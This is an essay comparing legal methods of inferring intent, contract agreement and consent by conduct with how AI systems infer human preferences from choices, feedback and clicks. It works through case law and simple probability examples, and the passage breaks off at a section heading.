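# What Courts' Methods of Inferring Intent Offer AI Systems That Infer Human Preferences

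## What do courts and preference-learning systems both have to work out from behavior?

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants using their behavior, statements or feedback. AI systems do it when they learn from choices, clicks, corrections and instructions. Courts have long done something similar. Judges and juries decide what people intended, knew or agreed to, and much of their evidence is what those people did. Both tasks are difficult because most acts are compatible with more than one state of mind.

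In *R v Moloney* (1985), a murder appeal in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, Lord Bridge gave the example of a man at London airport who boards a plane he knows is bound for Manchester. Manchester may be the last place the man wants to be, and he may have boarded only to escape pursuit. In Lord Bridge's view, he still intends to go there, because it is "a moral certainty" that he will arrive.

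Suppose an AI travel assistant has access to the boarding pass of the man in Lord Bridge's example. It might suggest a hotel in Manchester, watch for cheap fares on the route next month, or leave him alone. The court is right that he intended to go to Manchester, but that finding doesn't establish which of these he would want. If the assistant records that he likes Manchester, it mistakes his intention to go there for a preference.

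### Intention, motive, knowledge, consent and preference

Intention is the result a person acts to bring about, as distinct from results they merely foresee. The airport example does not quite fit that definition, because the man's aim is to get away. Lord Bridge counts the journey to Manchester as intended because it is almost certain to follow, and English judges argued for decades over how much foresight could count toward intention. Motive is the reason behind the intention, in this case escape. Knowledge matters separately, because if the man had misread the departures board, we could infer nothing about Manchester from his boarding. Consent is agreement to something that affects one's rights, and by traveling on a ticket he has probably agreed to the airline's terms, whether or not he read them. A standing preference is what he tends to want across many occasions, and one flight is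 weak evidence of that.

Criminal courts mostly look for intention or knowledge, because the definitions of serious offenses require them, and treat motive as evidence. In a contract dispute, the court asks whether the parties agreed, and to what. Courts seldom need to know anyone's standing preferences. AI systems usually try to infer these preferences, since a recommender has to make good choices in the future too. An assistant that follows instructions also has to infer the intention behind each one. A few recent systems try to infer motive. Preference models rarely represent consent separately, and tend to treat a click as a sign of liking.

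### How a court gets from evidence to a finding

Lord Bridge heard the appeal of a soldier who, at 22, had killed his stepfather with a single shotgun blast from about six feet, after a family party at which both drank heavily. The soldier told the police operator that he had just murdered his father. In his fuller account, the two had raced to load their guns, his stepfather had dared him to pull the trigger, and he had never aimed. "It was just a lark," he said. The crime was murder if he intended to kill or seriously injure his stepfather and manslaughter if he did not, and the shot was consistent with either.

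Evidence is the material from which a court may draw conclusions, in this case the telephone call, the state of the two guns, the blood alcohol reading and the testimony that the two men loved each other. A permissive inference is a conclusion that a judge or jury may, but need not, draw from the evidence. A presumption is stronger because it requires the court to accept one fact once a party has proved another, usually unless the opponent rebuts it. For example, courts in common-law countries have long presumed that a person is dead if nobody has had news of them for seven years.

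The burden of proof determines who loses if the court remains in doubt, and the standard of proof determines how sure the court must be. Lord Bridge's account of the soldier's case illustrates both. If the jurors were sure that he realized the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head, they had to convict him of murder. If they thought that, being drunk, he *might* not have realized it, they had to acquit him of murder and convict him of manslaughter. He did not have to prove his story, because the burden lay on the prosecution.

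In civil cases the usual standard is lower. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) concerned sales representatives who had sued a food distributor for overtime pay. The company argued that they were "outside salesmen", whom the statute exempts, and it had to prove this. The trial court required "clear and convincing" evidence and ruled against the company. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the company only had to meet the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. It left open whether the company could do so. Preponderance divides the risk of error roughly equally between the parties. American courts reserve the clear and convincing standard for graver matters, such as ending a parent's rights or committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, and require proof beyond reasonable doubt for criminal convictions.

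Once the court has applied its standard of proof, its finding does not reflect any remaining doubt. Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a House of Lords case about taking children into care, that the law works in a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden of proof does not meet it, the court treats the fact as not having happened.

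### How a machine learns what someone wants

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the person being modeled. In chess it is easy to write down, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For cleaning a table or choosing a pleasant drive, nobody knows quite what to write, so researchers try to recover the numbers from what people do. When the behavior is a demonstration of the task, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application they know of is Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Even so, many different reward functions can fit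 the same behavior.

Chatbot developers more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes the preferences people express reflect what they intend, but people who are hurried or misled may express something else.

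Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons and other such behavior as choices from a set of options, including options that nobody mentions. A person who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person prefers it to stop now rather than finish what it was doing. But nobody observes the set of options directly, and if the designer gets it wrong, the inference may be wrong too.

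### The exponential behavior model

To learn from a choice, a system needs a behavior model, meaning an assumption about how a person's wants, beliefs and errors produce their actions. In the commonest one, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value to the person). With the options written out, the probability of choosing *a* is

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,V(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,V(a'))}$$

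where *V*(*a*) is the value of option *a* and the sum on the bottom runs over everything the person could have done, so that the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this the Boltzmann or softmax model.

The parameter β describes how consistently the person picks the better option. Suppose one option is worth one unit more than the other. At β = 0 the person picks at random and chooses the better option half the time. At β = 1 they choose it 73 percent of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99 percent. A value of β means little without the unit because, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the probabilities depend on β multiplied by differences in value. If the values are restated in pence instead of pounds, β must be divided by 100 to give the same predictions.

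Many papers call β a rationality parameter, which suggests that it measures how rational someone is. Economists also read the same formula another way. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the person is weighing. (Rawat and Rust write 1/σ where others write β, and use β for something else.) This second reading is closer to the outlook of a court, where conduct that seems to make no sense may have an explanation that nobody has yet put in evidence.

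A more practical problem with a single fixed β is that it treats every mistake as random noise, when many mistakes are systematic. Horter and colleagues therefore use a language model to estimate how likely each recorded preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower β for the suspect ones so that they count for less. Models trained this way favored biased answers less often, even when biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one. The biased labels were simulated, however, not collected from real annotators. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) goes further and gives each feature of a choice its own β to account for what the person was paying attention to.

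### A small calculation

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the observed conduct is under one hypothesis than under another. We can calculate one for the airport example by supposing that five planes are about to leave, one of them for Manchester. One hypothesis is that the man wants to be in Manchester, which is worth 3 units to him while the other cities are worth nothing. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.83 that he chooses the Manchester plane. The other hypothesis is that he only wants to get out of London, so all five planes suit him equally and the probability is 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.83 divided by 0.2, or about 4.2 in favor of his wanting to be in Manchester. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of about 81 percent.

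Small changes in the assumptions undo this result. At β = 0.1 the ratio drops to about 1.3, so boarding is very weak evidence. If only one plane was leaving, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and boarding is no evidence for either explanation. New evidence can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the man bought his ticket minutes earlier, in cash, with no luggage, as one in a hundred ordinary travelers and half of all fugitives do. That gives a ratio of 50 in favor of his being a fugitive. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given his reason for traveling, the combined odds are about 12 to 1 that he was fleeing.

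Courts weigh evidence in a similar way, but they seldom use numbers. Lord Bridge refused to equate intention with foreseeing a result as likely beyond some set probability, partly because he thought degrees of probability could not be defined precisely across the variety of human affairs.

### Reading motives from a screen

In the airport calculation, the two candidate motives were given in advance. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must generate the candidates itself from a person's computer use. Software takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and a language model turns them into plain observations. One was that a user asked a chatbot to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then complained that the result was pretentious. A second model groups observations that conflict or recur and proposes a motive for each group. One observation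 can support several motives. The system repeats this step across days to distinguish motives that appear in different settings from passing ones. For the user above, it inferred that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible.

In a first study, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, to statements about themselves. Some statements came from the new system and some from an earlier one that mainly reports facts and habits. The new system's statements scored far higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The researchers conclude that the system gains depth without losing accuracy, because the accuracy gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That conclusion is generous, because with only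 nine participants, a gap of this size could well be real.

The second study tested whether the inferred motives were useful. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their own tasks. Half of the proposals drew on the inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the motive-based proposals scored higher for addressing people's underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84), and the two kinds scored the same for immediate usefulness.

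One of the system's mistakes was to tell a participant that the tension between cooking with friends and his research was a problem. He agreed that the tension existed but not that it was a problem. Another participant found the statements about her skewed because the software had observed her only during spring break. The participants' own judgments, good and bad, were the only check on whether a motive was real. People may also accept an account of themselves because it is striking, and one participant did call some of the statements "dramatized".

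### One dispute, or a stream of guesses

A court looks back at particular events, even when it must make a forecast. English family judges must sometimes decide whether a child is likely to come to harm. Family Law's *standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008), a report on the judgment in which Lord Hoffmann spoke of 0 and 1, records the ruling that only a proven past event can establish that likelihood. An AI system guesses what to recommend, draft or do next. It doesn't need to round its estimate to 0 or 1, and can keep it at 81 percent until the man does something else.

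A lawsuit also has two sides, and each has a reason to offer the explanation that the other left out. If the man's destination mattered in court, his lawyer would point out that only one plane was leaving. When an assistant stores a conclusion about its user, nobody is there to offer the other explanation. The participant who liked to cook could object because researchers showed him the statement and asked for his opinion, which most recommenders don't do.

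Courts also put their reasoning on record, where a higher court can correct it. The soldier's trial judge had given the jury a standard textbook's definition of intention, which equated it with foresight of a probable result. The House of Lords could identify those words, explain what was wrong with them and tell judges to stop using them, though this took two and a half years from the conviction, with the soldier in custody throughout. The Google Maps model has 360 million parameters and no written reasoning for an appeal court to correct. Anyone who proposes to bring legal methods into AI has to deal with that, as well as with the number of guesses. But the assistant can ask the man whether he wants to be in Manchester before it books the hotel, whereas a court can only ask afterwards, when he has a lot to gain or lose by his answer.

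## Does contract law look for what a person meant or for what their conduct showed?

Contract law looks mostly for what a person's conduct showed. In a dispute, each party has a financial stake in what they claim to have meant, and common-law courts have long been reluctant to decide cases by what the parties privately meant. They generally apply the objective theory, which judges agreement by what a person's words and conduct reasonably conveyed, rather than the subjective theory, which judges it by what the parties actually had in mind. The two theories usually give the same answer, since most people mean roughly what they appear to mean. They can give different answers when someone jokes, misspeaks or uses a word in a private sense, and an AI system that learns from people's words and choices will encounter all three.

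### The case for each theory

The subjective theory holds that courts enforce contracts because the parties chose to bind themselves. Solan (2007), in *Contract as Agreement*, defends a version of it against the objective theory that American law schools usually teach. Courts enforce a deal when both people believe they have made one, even if an outsider would have heard no promise, and they refuse when neither person believes it, however serious the deal looked. McLauchlan (2025), in *A Uniform Approach to Contract Formation and Interpretation*, gives the example of an owner who signs a sham sale of his land to a friend to delay a forced sale by his lender. The document looks like a contract, but neither of them is bound by it. By Solan's count, the objective theory fails to explain about half of the basic situations.

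Under the objective theory, courts judge a person's agreement from the position of the other party, who can see only that person's words and conduct. In 1911 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that even if twenty bishops proved that a party had meant something other than the usual sense of his words, the court would still hold him to the usual sense, unless there was a mutual mistake or something similar. Adam Smith had given a reason for this in his lectures of the 1760s. If promises bound people only because they intended to be bound, an insincere promise would bind nobody, even though the hearer depends on it just as much as on a sincere one.

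The usual English formula comes from *Smith v Hughes* (1871). If a man behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he was agreeing to the other side's terms, and the other side makes the contract on that belief, he is bound as if he had meant to agree. McLauchlan stresses that the other side must actually have held the belief, so a person who knows the appearance is false cannot take advantage of it.

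Solan offers two justifications for holding people to what they appear to mean, and the two have different implications when the listener is a machine. The first is that a word's ordinary meaning is a good proxy for what the speaker meant, because people usually intend the ordinary sense. The second is a kind of estoppel, the legal rule that stops a person from going back on something they led another to believe.

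### Perillo's challenge to the usual history

In well-known American accounts, Lawrence Friedman, Morton Horwitz and Grant Gilmore argue that courts looked for a "meeting of the minds" until the nineteenth century, when the objective theory replaced that approach to suit a national market and its businessmen. Gilmore credited the change to Oliver Wendell Holmes, the scholar and later Supreme Court justice. In *The Origins of the Objective Theory of Contract Formation and Interpretation* (2000), Perillo argues that all three accounts are seriously flawed and that objective approaches had dominated for centuries.

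In *Doctor and Student*, an early sixteenth-century dialogue on English law, a man promises twenty pounds to whoever marries his daughter, and he must pay even if he never thought himself bound. In an older case, a landholder gave up his rights over an abbot's land in return for a small field, but his deed did not name the recipient. The court held the deed void, even though anyone could see that he meant the abbot.

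Mid-nineteenth-century judges talked about the meeting of minds, but Perillo finds that this seldom changed the result. The rules of evidence barred the parties from testifying, so courts had to infer their intent from documents, disinterested witnesses and circumstances. Once legislatures let parties testify, a subjective rule would have allowed anyone to escape a bargain by swearing to a private thought that nobody could check, and courts reaffirmed the objective approach about a dozen years before Holmes published his theory. Solan notes that historians still disagree about the earlier roots. If Perillo is right, the modern objective theory owes a good deal to distrust of witnesses with something to gain.

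### Four cases

Charles Embry ran the sample department of a dry goods company in St. Louis. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Embry v. Hargadine-McKittrick Dry Goods Co* (1905), the first of two appeals, records that his contract expired on December 15, 1903. On December 23 he told the company's president, Thomas McKittrick, that he would leave unless he got another year, and that he had little time left to find other work. By Embry's account, McKittrick replied "Go ahead, you're all right" and told him not to worry. The company dismissed him on March 1. McKittrick testified that he had never meant to renew the contract, and at a second trial the judge told the jury that the contract was renewed only if both men had intended to renew it.

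In the second appeal, *Embry v. Hargadine* (1907), Judge Goode held that this instruction was wrong, because McKittrick's inner intention could not prevent a contract if the words were enough to make one. The objective theory is most persuasive here because Embry relied on what he heard and stopped looking for other work. Goode added that inner intention could not make a contract either. Solan disputes this, at least where both sides have the same intention.

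In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Justice Buchanan of Virginia's highest court considered a farm sale that the seller said was a joke. On the Saturday before Christmas in 1952, a lumberman named Lucy was drinking whiskey with Zehmer in Zehmer's restaurant and bet that Zehmer wouldn't take $50,000 for his 471.6-acre farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, then rewrote it at Lucy's request so that Zehmer's wife could sign too. Zehmer testified that he was "high as a Georgia pine" and only wanted to make Lucy admit that he didn't have the money. He had whispered to his wife that it was a joke. Lucy pocketed the paper, got his brother to put up half the money the next day, and had a lawyer examining the title by Monday.

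In Lucy v. Zehmer, Justice Buchanan thought the sale was serious, but held that it would bind Zehmer even if he had been joking, because Lucy reasonably believed it was serious. Zehmer's whisper to his wife that it was a joke did not help him, since both Zehmers said that Lucy was not supposed to hear it. Buchanan allowed one exception, for cases where the other party knows that the speaker means something unusual by his words, so Lucy would probably have lost if he had overheard the whisper.

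Richman and Schmelzer (2012), in *When Money Grew on Trees*, found in local records that Lucy was a middleman for the pulp and paper industry during a chaotic rush for timberland. Within eight years he had made about $142,000 from the farm. Richman and Schmelzer argue that a reasonable person who knew about the boom might have doubted that Zehmer meant to sell. This is a serious objection because the reasonable person is someone in Lucy's position, and Lucy knew what timber was worth. The court had only some brief depositions, and its reasonable observer knew nothing about the timber market.

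In *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc.* (1999), John Leonard tried to hold Pepsico to the literal words of a television commercial. The commercial showed a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at his school, over the caption "7,000,000 Pepsi Points". Pepsico's catalog let customers buy points for ten cents each, so Leonard sent in fifteen points and a check for $700,008.50 for a jet that cost about $23 million. Judge Wood ruled against him without a trial. She noted, among other reasons, that the catalog did not list the jet, that no school would let a student land a fighter jet there, and that earning the points by drinking Pepsi would take roughly 190 Pepsis a day for a hundred years.

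The reasonable meaning of the commercial was therefore far from its literal one. Wood refused to let Leonard investigate what the company had privately intended, because the test was objective. Wood also rejected his request for a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation", who he argued would see the commercial differently from a federal judge. Few people would dispute the result, but it relied on one judge to decide what everyone would find obvious.

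The Court of Exchequer's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) concerned 125 bales of cotton due to arrive in Liverpool from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered the cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October ship. The seller's lawyer argued that any ship called *Peerless* would do. One judge compared this to selling wine from a particular estate when there are two estates with the same name.

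Textbooks often cite the case for the idea that there was no *consensus ad idem* (agreement on the same thing), a phrase that came from the buyers' lawyer. The court stopped his argument and gave judgment for the buyers in one line, without reasons. It was ruling only on whether the buyers' account would be a good defense if true, so nobody had yet proved what either side meant. The result fits both theories, because on the buyers' account the two sides meant different ships and the contract's words fit both equally well.

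### Whose meaning prevails under § 201

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the case law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its rules on whether a contract exists are largely objective. Section 2 defines a promise as a display of intention that justifies the other person in thinking the speaker is committed (Davis, 2017, *Contracts in United States Common Law*). Section 201 governs what the words of an agreement mean, and Solan calls it both objective and subjective. A court can apply it in three steps.

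1. If both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs, however strange it would seem to an outsider.
2. If their meanings differed, one party's meaning governs when that party did not know of the other's and the other did know of theirs. The same goes for a party who had no *reason* to know, against one who did.
3. In every other case, neither party has to accept the other's meaning, even if that leaves them with no contract.

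In *When Are Contracts Legally Binding*, a short talk for students, Barnett calls the rule about shared meanings a "subjective twist" in modern contract law. When the parties disagree about the meaning, he says, the one whose understanding matches the reasonable meaning wins.

We can apply all three steps to McLauchlan's example of a misunderstanding. Sam signs an agreement to sell Betty two lots of land. The written price is $400,000, but Sam has always meant $400,000 per lot. Suppose Betty meant that too, because they had been negotiating a price per lot, and someone left the words "per lot" out of the agreement. The total price is then $800,000, although any stranger reading the document would say it was $400,000.

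Now suppose Betty meant $400,000 for everything. If she realized that Sam meant a price per lot and kept quiet, and he did not know what she meant, Sam's meaning controls under § 201 and she owes $800,000. The result is the same if she failed to notice but should have, because every conversation had been about a price per lot, and Sam had no reason to suspect the difference. If every conversation had instead been about a single sum for the whole property, Sam should have known how Betty would read the figure. He then gets $400,000, even if reliable witnesses could prove that he meant a price per lot.

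McLauchlan, describing New Zealand law, is more cautious about the case where Betty kept quiet. Because of what she knew, she cannot buy at $400,000. But Sam gets $800,000 only if she also gave him reasonable grounds to believe that she accepted his price. Otherwise there is no contract.

Finally, suppose the emails switched between a price per lot and a total, so that neither side had better reason to spot the problem. Neither meaning prevails, and Sam keeps his land. A court may reach a similar result through the burden of proof. In a 1960 New York case, a buyer had ordered "chicken" and complained that it received old birds fit only for stewing. The buyer lost because it could not prove that "chicken" meant young birds. McLauchlan thinks the seller would probably have lost too if it had sued.

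### Ignoring what both sides meant

Some courts have applied the objective theory even where the evidence showed what both parties intended. McLauchlan recalls a New Zealand judge who found that two companies believed they had concluded a binding property deal, but held that their belief was irrelevant because the test was what a reasonable person would have inferred. McLauchlan calls this "objectivity gone mad". The reasonable-person test is a way to infer what people meant when their intentions are unknown, but this judge already knew what both companies believed.

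McLauchlan wants courts to look at what the parties communicated to each other, not at testimony about their private thoughts. In one shipping case, a charterer could end the hire of a vessel "after 12 months' trading". The phrase could mean at the end of the twelve months or at any time from then on. The negotiations showed that the parties had used "after" in the first sense, so the charterer could not pull out in month 17. New Zealand's Supreme Court approved this "private dictionary" principle in 2021. The House of Lords had rejected it in 2009, and English courts still generally refuse to use negotiations to interpret a contract. Lord Leggatt, now a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has said that what the parties actually meant is irrelevant to interpretation, and that a court should assume they were reasonable people using the language to express a common intention.

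Defenders of the English rule argue that people need to be able to rely on documents. If old emails can change what a contract means, the outcome of a dispute becomes harder to predict and trials take longer. Someone who later buys the contract, or lends money in reliance on it, may never have seen the emails. McLauchlan replies that excluding clear evidence also creates uncertainty, because it lets a party argue for a meaning he knows nobody intended. He would have judges control the costs, and would let them consider less of the background when the parties knew that outsiders would rely on the document. I think this answers the objection for the two original parties, but less fully for an outsider, who needs to know what the words mean before a dispute starts.

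### What changes when the listener is an assistant

Suppose a user in Chicago asks an AI assistant to find her a flight to Manchester. It picks one to England, and she says she meant Manchester, New Hampshire. Unlike Embry, who had given up his chance of another job, the assistant has given up nothing, so insisting on England because a reasonable traveler would have meant England would be absurd.

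Solan's two justifications give different results when applied to an AI assistant, which he was not discussing. The estoppel argument mostly doesn't apply, because the assistant has no interest of its own to protect against the user. The proxy argument still applies, because people who say "Manchester" usually mean the city most people mean by it. Perillo's worry about self-serving testimony is also less serious here, because a user gains nothing by lying about which city she wants. But a user who hopes to get past a safety rule may well lie about a purpose.

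An AI assistant should treat the ordinary meaning of a request as a starting estimate that better evidence can overturn. Suppose nine in ten Chicago users who ask for a ticket to Manchester mean the English city, but this user has just reserved a hotel room in New Hampshire. If that reservation is 20 times as likely when a user means Manchester, New Hampshire, as when she means the English city, the odds shift from 9 to 1 for England to 20 to 9 for New Hampshire, a probability of about 69 percent. New Hampshire is now the best guess, but that probability is weak support for buying a nonrefundable ticket. If twenty bishops had heard her talk about New Hampshire, their testimony would be excellent evidence, and the assistant would have no reason to ignore it.

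Reliance matters again once someone else is involved. If the assistant emails a hotel to accept its price, the hotel sees only the email, and the user may have to pay that price even if she meant something else. Courts apply similar reasoning when the acceptance is a click or an emoji. The user may also rely on what an assistant says. A Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer.

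### Rane's reasonable person standard

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) uses that ruling as an example in proposing that researchers make reasonable behavior an explicit goal for AI systems. It draws on all four cases above and on negligence and criminal law. Part of the aim is for systems to make reasonable mistakes, which people can anticipate and work around more easily than bizarre ones. The reasonable person also differs from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving.

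Rane offers no test or training method, and doubts that a few numerical measures could capture reasonableness. Rane also notes that nobody wants a system that plays Go or predicts protein structures to do only what a reasonable human would do. People can challenge a claim about what is reasonable in court, so those affected by an AI system would need explanations that a layperson could use to do the same. The paper adds that standards differ between places, so a system built in the United States to spot poachers in African parks might flag a farmer who is protecting his livestock.

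Most of the proposal concerns how an AI system should behave and how people will understand what it says. For inferring what people want, the standard mainly helps prevent absurdly literal readings like Leonard's. It is a poor guide to the preferences of someone unusual. For example, if a user likes layovers, an assistant shouldn't treat that as a mistake and steer her toward what the typical traveler prefers.

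A designer also has to decide what the reasonable observer knows. Perillo describes a range of standards, from general usage, to the usage of a trade or locality, to the understanding of a reasonable person in the recipient's position. For an assistant with one user, the recipient's position is usually best because it includes everything the user has told the assistant. Anyone who imagines the observer may substitute their own reading for the observer's, a mistake people often make.

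### Private meanings and missing ones

The private dictionary principle is easier to apply to AI assistants. If a user has told her assistant that "the office" means her studio at home, it should send her packages there, much as a human agent must use what he knows of his principal's meaning. In the shipping case, however, both sides had discussed the word before signing. An assistant that infers a private meaning from a few clicks is only guessing, and should show the user that meaning before relying on it.

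The third step of § 201 may be the most useful, because preference learning has no standard way to reach that result. Suppose a developer asks people to compare two answers to the Manchester request, one for each city. Half of them take the request to mean England and half New Hampshire, and each picks the matching answer. Under the exponential model, a reward model trained on those choices will learn to score the two answers equally. It would learn the same scores if everyone had understood the request the same way and had no preference between the answers. A court that hears about two ships called *Peerless* would distinguish a misunderstanding about which ship was meant from indifference between the ships.

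## When do acts, clicks or silence count as agreement?

People often make contracts without saying that they agree. Someone who lets a barber cut his hair owes the usual price, even if neither of them mentioned money. Lawyers call this a contract implied in fact, because the conduct is evidence of a real agreement. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, stated two conditions for showing agreement by conduct. The person must intend the conduct, and must know, or have reason to know, that the other party may infer agreement from it. A woman who scratches her ear at an auction meets the first condition, but she meets the second only if she has reason to know that the auctioneer may take it as a bid.

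The second condition weakens the comparison between clicks and agreement. People who stop scrolling to look at a video intend to stop, but few think about what a recommender system will infer from it.

### A thumbs-up for 87 tonnes of flax

Chris Achter runs a grain farm in Saskatchewan. According to the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), the farm had made fifteen to twenty contracts with South West Terminal, a grain company, since about 2012. In 2020 they began making contracts by text message. That July the company's buyer, Kent Mickleborough, signed a contract for durum wheat and texted Achter a photo of the front page, asking him to confirm the terms. Achter replied "Looks good" and added that he couldn't work out how to sign on his new phone. He answered the next two contracts with "Ok" and "Yup". The farm delivered the grain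 and got paid under all three contracts.

On March 26, 2021, Mickleborough texted farmers that he would pay $17 a bushel for flax delivered that fall. After talking to Achter by phone, he texted him a photograph of a contract for 87 tonnes, to be delivered in "Nov". He added the message "Please confirm flax contract". Achter sent back a thumbs-up emoji and nothing else. His flax crop later failed, and he delivered none. By the end of November the price had risen to $41 a bushel. The company sued for the difference, which came to 82,200.21 Canadian dollars.

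Achter said the emoji meant only that he had received the contract. He expected the full terms to follow by fax or email, and said he would have insisted on an "act of God" clause to excuse him if the crop failed, since he had not yet grown the flax. In June 2023 Justice Keene decided the case on written evidence, without a trial, and ruled for the company. He held that a reasonable bystander who knew the background would take the emoji as approval, like the short replies before it. Achter had never told Mickleborough that he wanted the clause. Achter's lawyers warned of a flood of lawsuits over what other emojis mean. According to Lawson Lundell's *Next-Generation Contract Formation*, Keene answered that courts would have to be ready for them.

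In December 2024 the appeal court upheld the ruling by two votes to one, although all three judges agreed there was a contract. Chief Justice Leurer wrote that Keene would have been wrong to say that a thumbs-up always means "I agree". He compared the thumbs-up to an "X", which can mark disagreement, test a pen or serve as a signature, depending on the circumstances.

The judges disagreed about whether Achter had *signed* the contract. He had left the space for his signature blank. A Saskatchewan statute generally prevents a party from enforcing a sale of goods worth $50 or more in court unless the other party has signed a written note of it. The majority held that the emoji and the data identifying Achter's phone met this requirement because together they identified him and showed that he agreed. Justice Barrington-Foote dissented, arguing that a signature also makes people stop and think,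 and that under the majority's approach any "yes" texted from a known phone would count as a signature.

Ilg (2025), in *I Do Solemnly*, sides with the dissent on this point. Achter may have known he was agreeing, but he had no idea he was signing anything. Ilg argues that, by the majority's logic, writing a return address on an envelope would count as signing the letter inside. Ilg still thinks the result was fair, because if the crop had come in, Achter would probably have delivered it and expected to be paid as usual. I find that harder to imagine with flax at $41. The case ended on July 24, when the Supreme Court of Canada refused the farm leave to appeal (*Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd*, 2025).

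### How the history gave the emoji its meaning

Ilg (2023), in *Thumbs Up, Bruh*, doubts that the same emoji would have bound two strangers. Someone who writes out a contract, signs it and sends a photograph seems to be asking for a signature in return. But Mickleborough had repeatedly accepted short texts instead, so both men knew that one would be enough. Goldman, in *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada*, also thinks a court might have been less confident if the two had never dealt with each other.

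Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of what the history adds. If something has happened *s* times out of *n*, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will happen next time. Before any dealings, the probability that a short reply from Achter means acceptance is 1/2. After three acceptances out of three, it is 4/5, which would satisfy the civil standard of proof even without the phone call. But the rule assumes that all the occasions are alike, and Achter's best argument was that this one was different. It may have been the first time he had sold grain that he had yet to grow.

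An AI assistant could learn what a symbol means to each user in the same way. One person may give an answer a thumbs-up because it is correct, and another because she has read it and wants to move on. The assistant should also notice when the context changes, because what a user meant by a thumbs-up on restaurant suggestions is poor evidence of what she means by one on a draft resignation letter.

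### Silence

The classic English case on silence is *Felthouse v. Bindley* (1862). Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew, but they had misunderstood each other about the price. He wrote offering to split the difference, at £30 15s, and said that if he heard no more he would consider the horse his. The nephew didn't reply, but he told Bindley, who was about to auction his farm stock, to keep the horse out of the sale because it was already sold. Bindley sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him. The uncle lost because he had no right to make his nephew write back to avoid a sale.

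The rule is sensible, since without it anyone could impose a contract on a stranger by sending a letter. It is harder to defend in this case, where the nephew did want his uncle to have the horse and had told a third person so. Section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* starts from the same rule but allows exceptions. Silence can count as acceptance when:

- someone takes the benefit of services that they could have refused, with reason to know that the other side expected payment;
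- the person making the offer has said that silence will do, and the person who stays silent intends to accept;
- previous dealings, or something else about the situation, make it reasonable to expect a refusal if the person doesn't want the deal.

A person may also accept by treating offered goods as their own. Under the second exception, the nephew would probably have accepted his uncle's offer. The exception doesn't let the uncle impose a sale, because it also requires the nephew to intend one.

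An assistant that tells a user "I'll assume you prefer window seats unless you say otherwise" is treating silence as agreement, as the uncle did. How much her silence shows depends on how often she corrects the assistant's mistakes. Suppose she corrects nine out of ten wrong guesses and never objects to a right one. Silence is then ten times as likely if the guess is right as if it is wrong, so it is good evidence. If she corrects only one in ten, silence is only about 1.1 times as likely if the guess is right, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Relying on her past corrections in this way is close to the Restatement's exception for previous dealings. The assistant can measure how often she corrects mistakes, for example by asking her about a sample of guesses that she let pass.

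### A raised arm

People can also consent by conduct to something done to their bodies. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), a young woman was sailing to Boston, where quarantine officers vaccinated or detained immigrants who had no certificate of protection against smallpox. She joined a line of about two hundred women waiting for the ship's surgeon, who told her that her arm had no vaccination mark. She replied that an earlier vaccination had left no mark. When he said he would vaccinate her again, she held up her arm. She took the certificate, used it at quarantine and later sued the company for assault.

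The highest court in Massachusetts ruled against her because the surgeon could go only by her behavior, "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been". The court was applying the objective theory, which is a fair way to decide whether the surgeon did wrong but doesn't show that she wanted the vaccination. She had told him why she thought it unnecessary, she faced trouble at quarantine if she refused, and people often comply with an official when everyone around them does.

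### Three screens and a gym subscription

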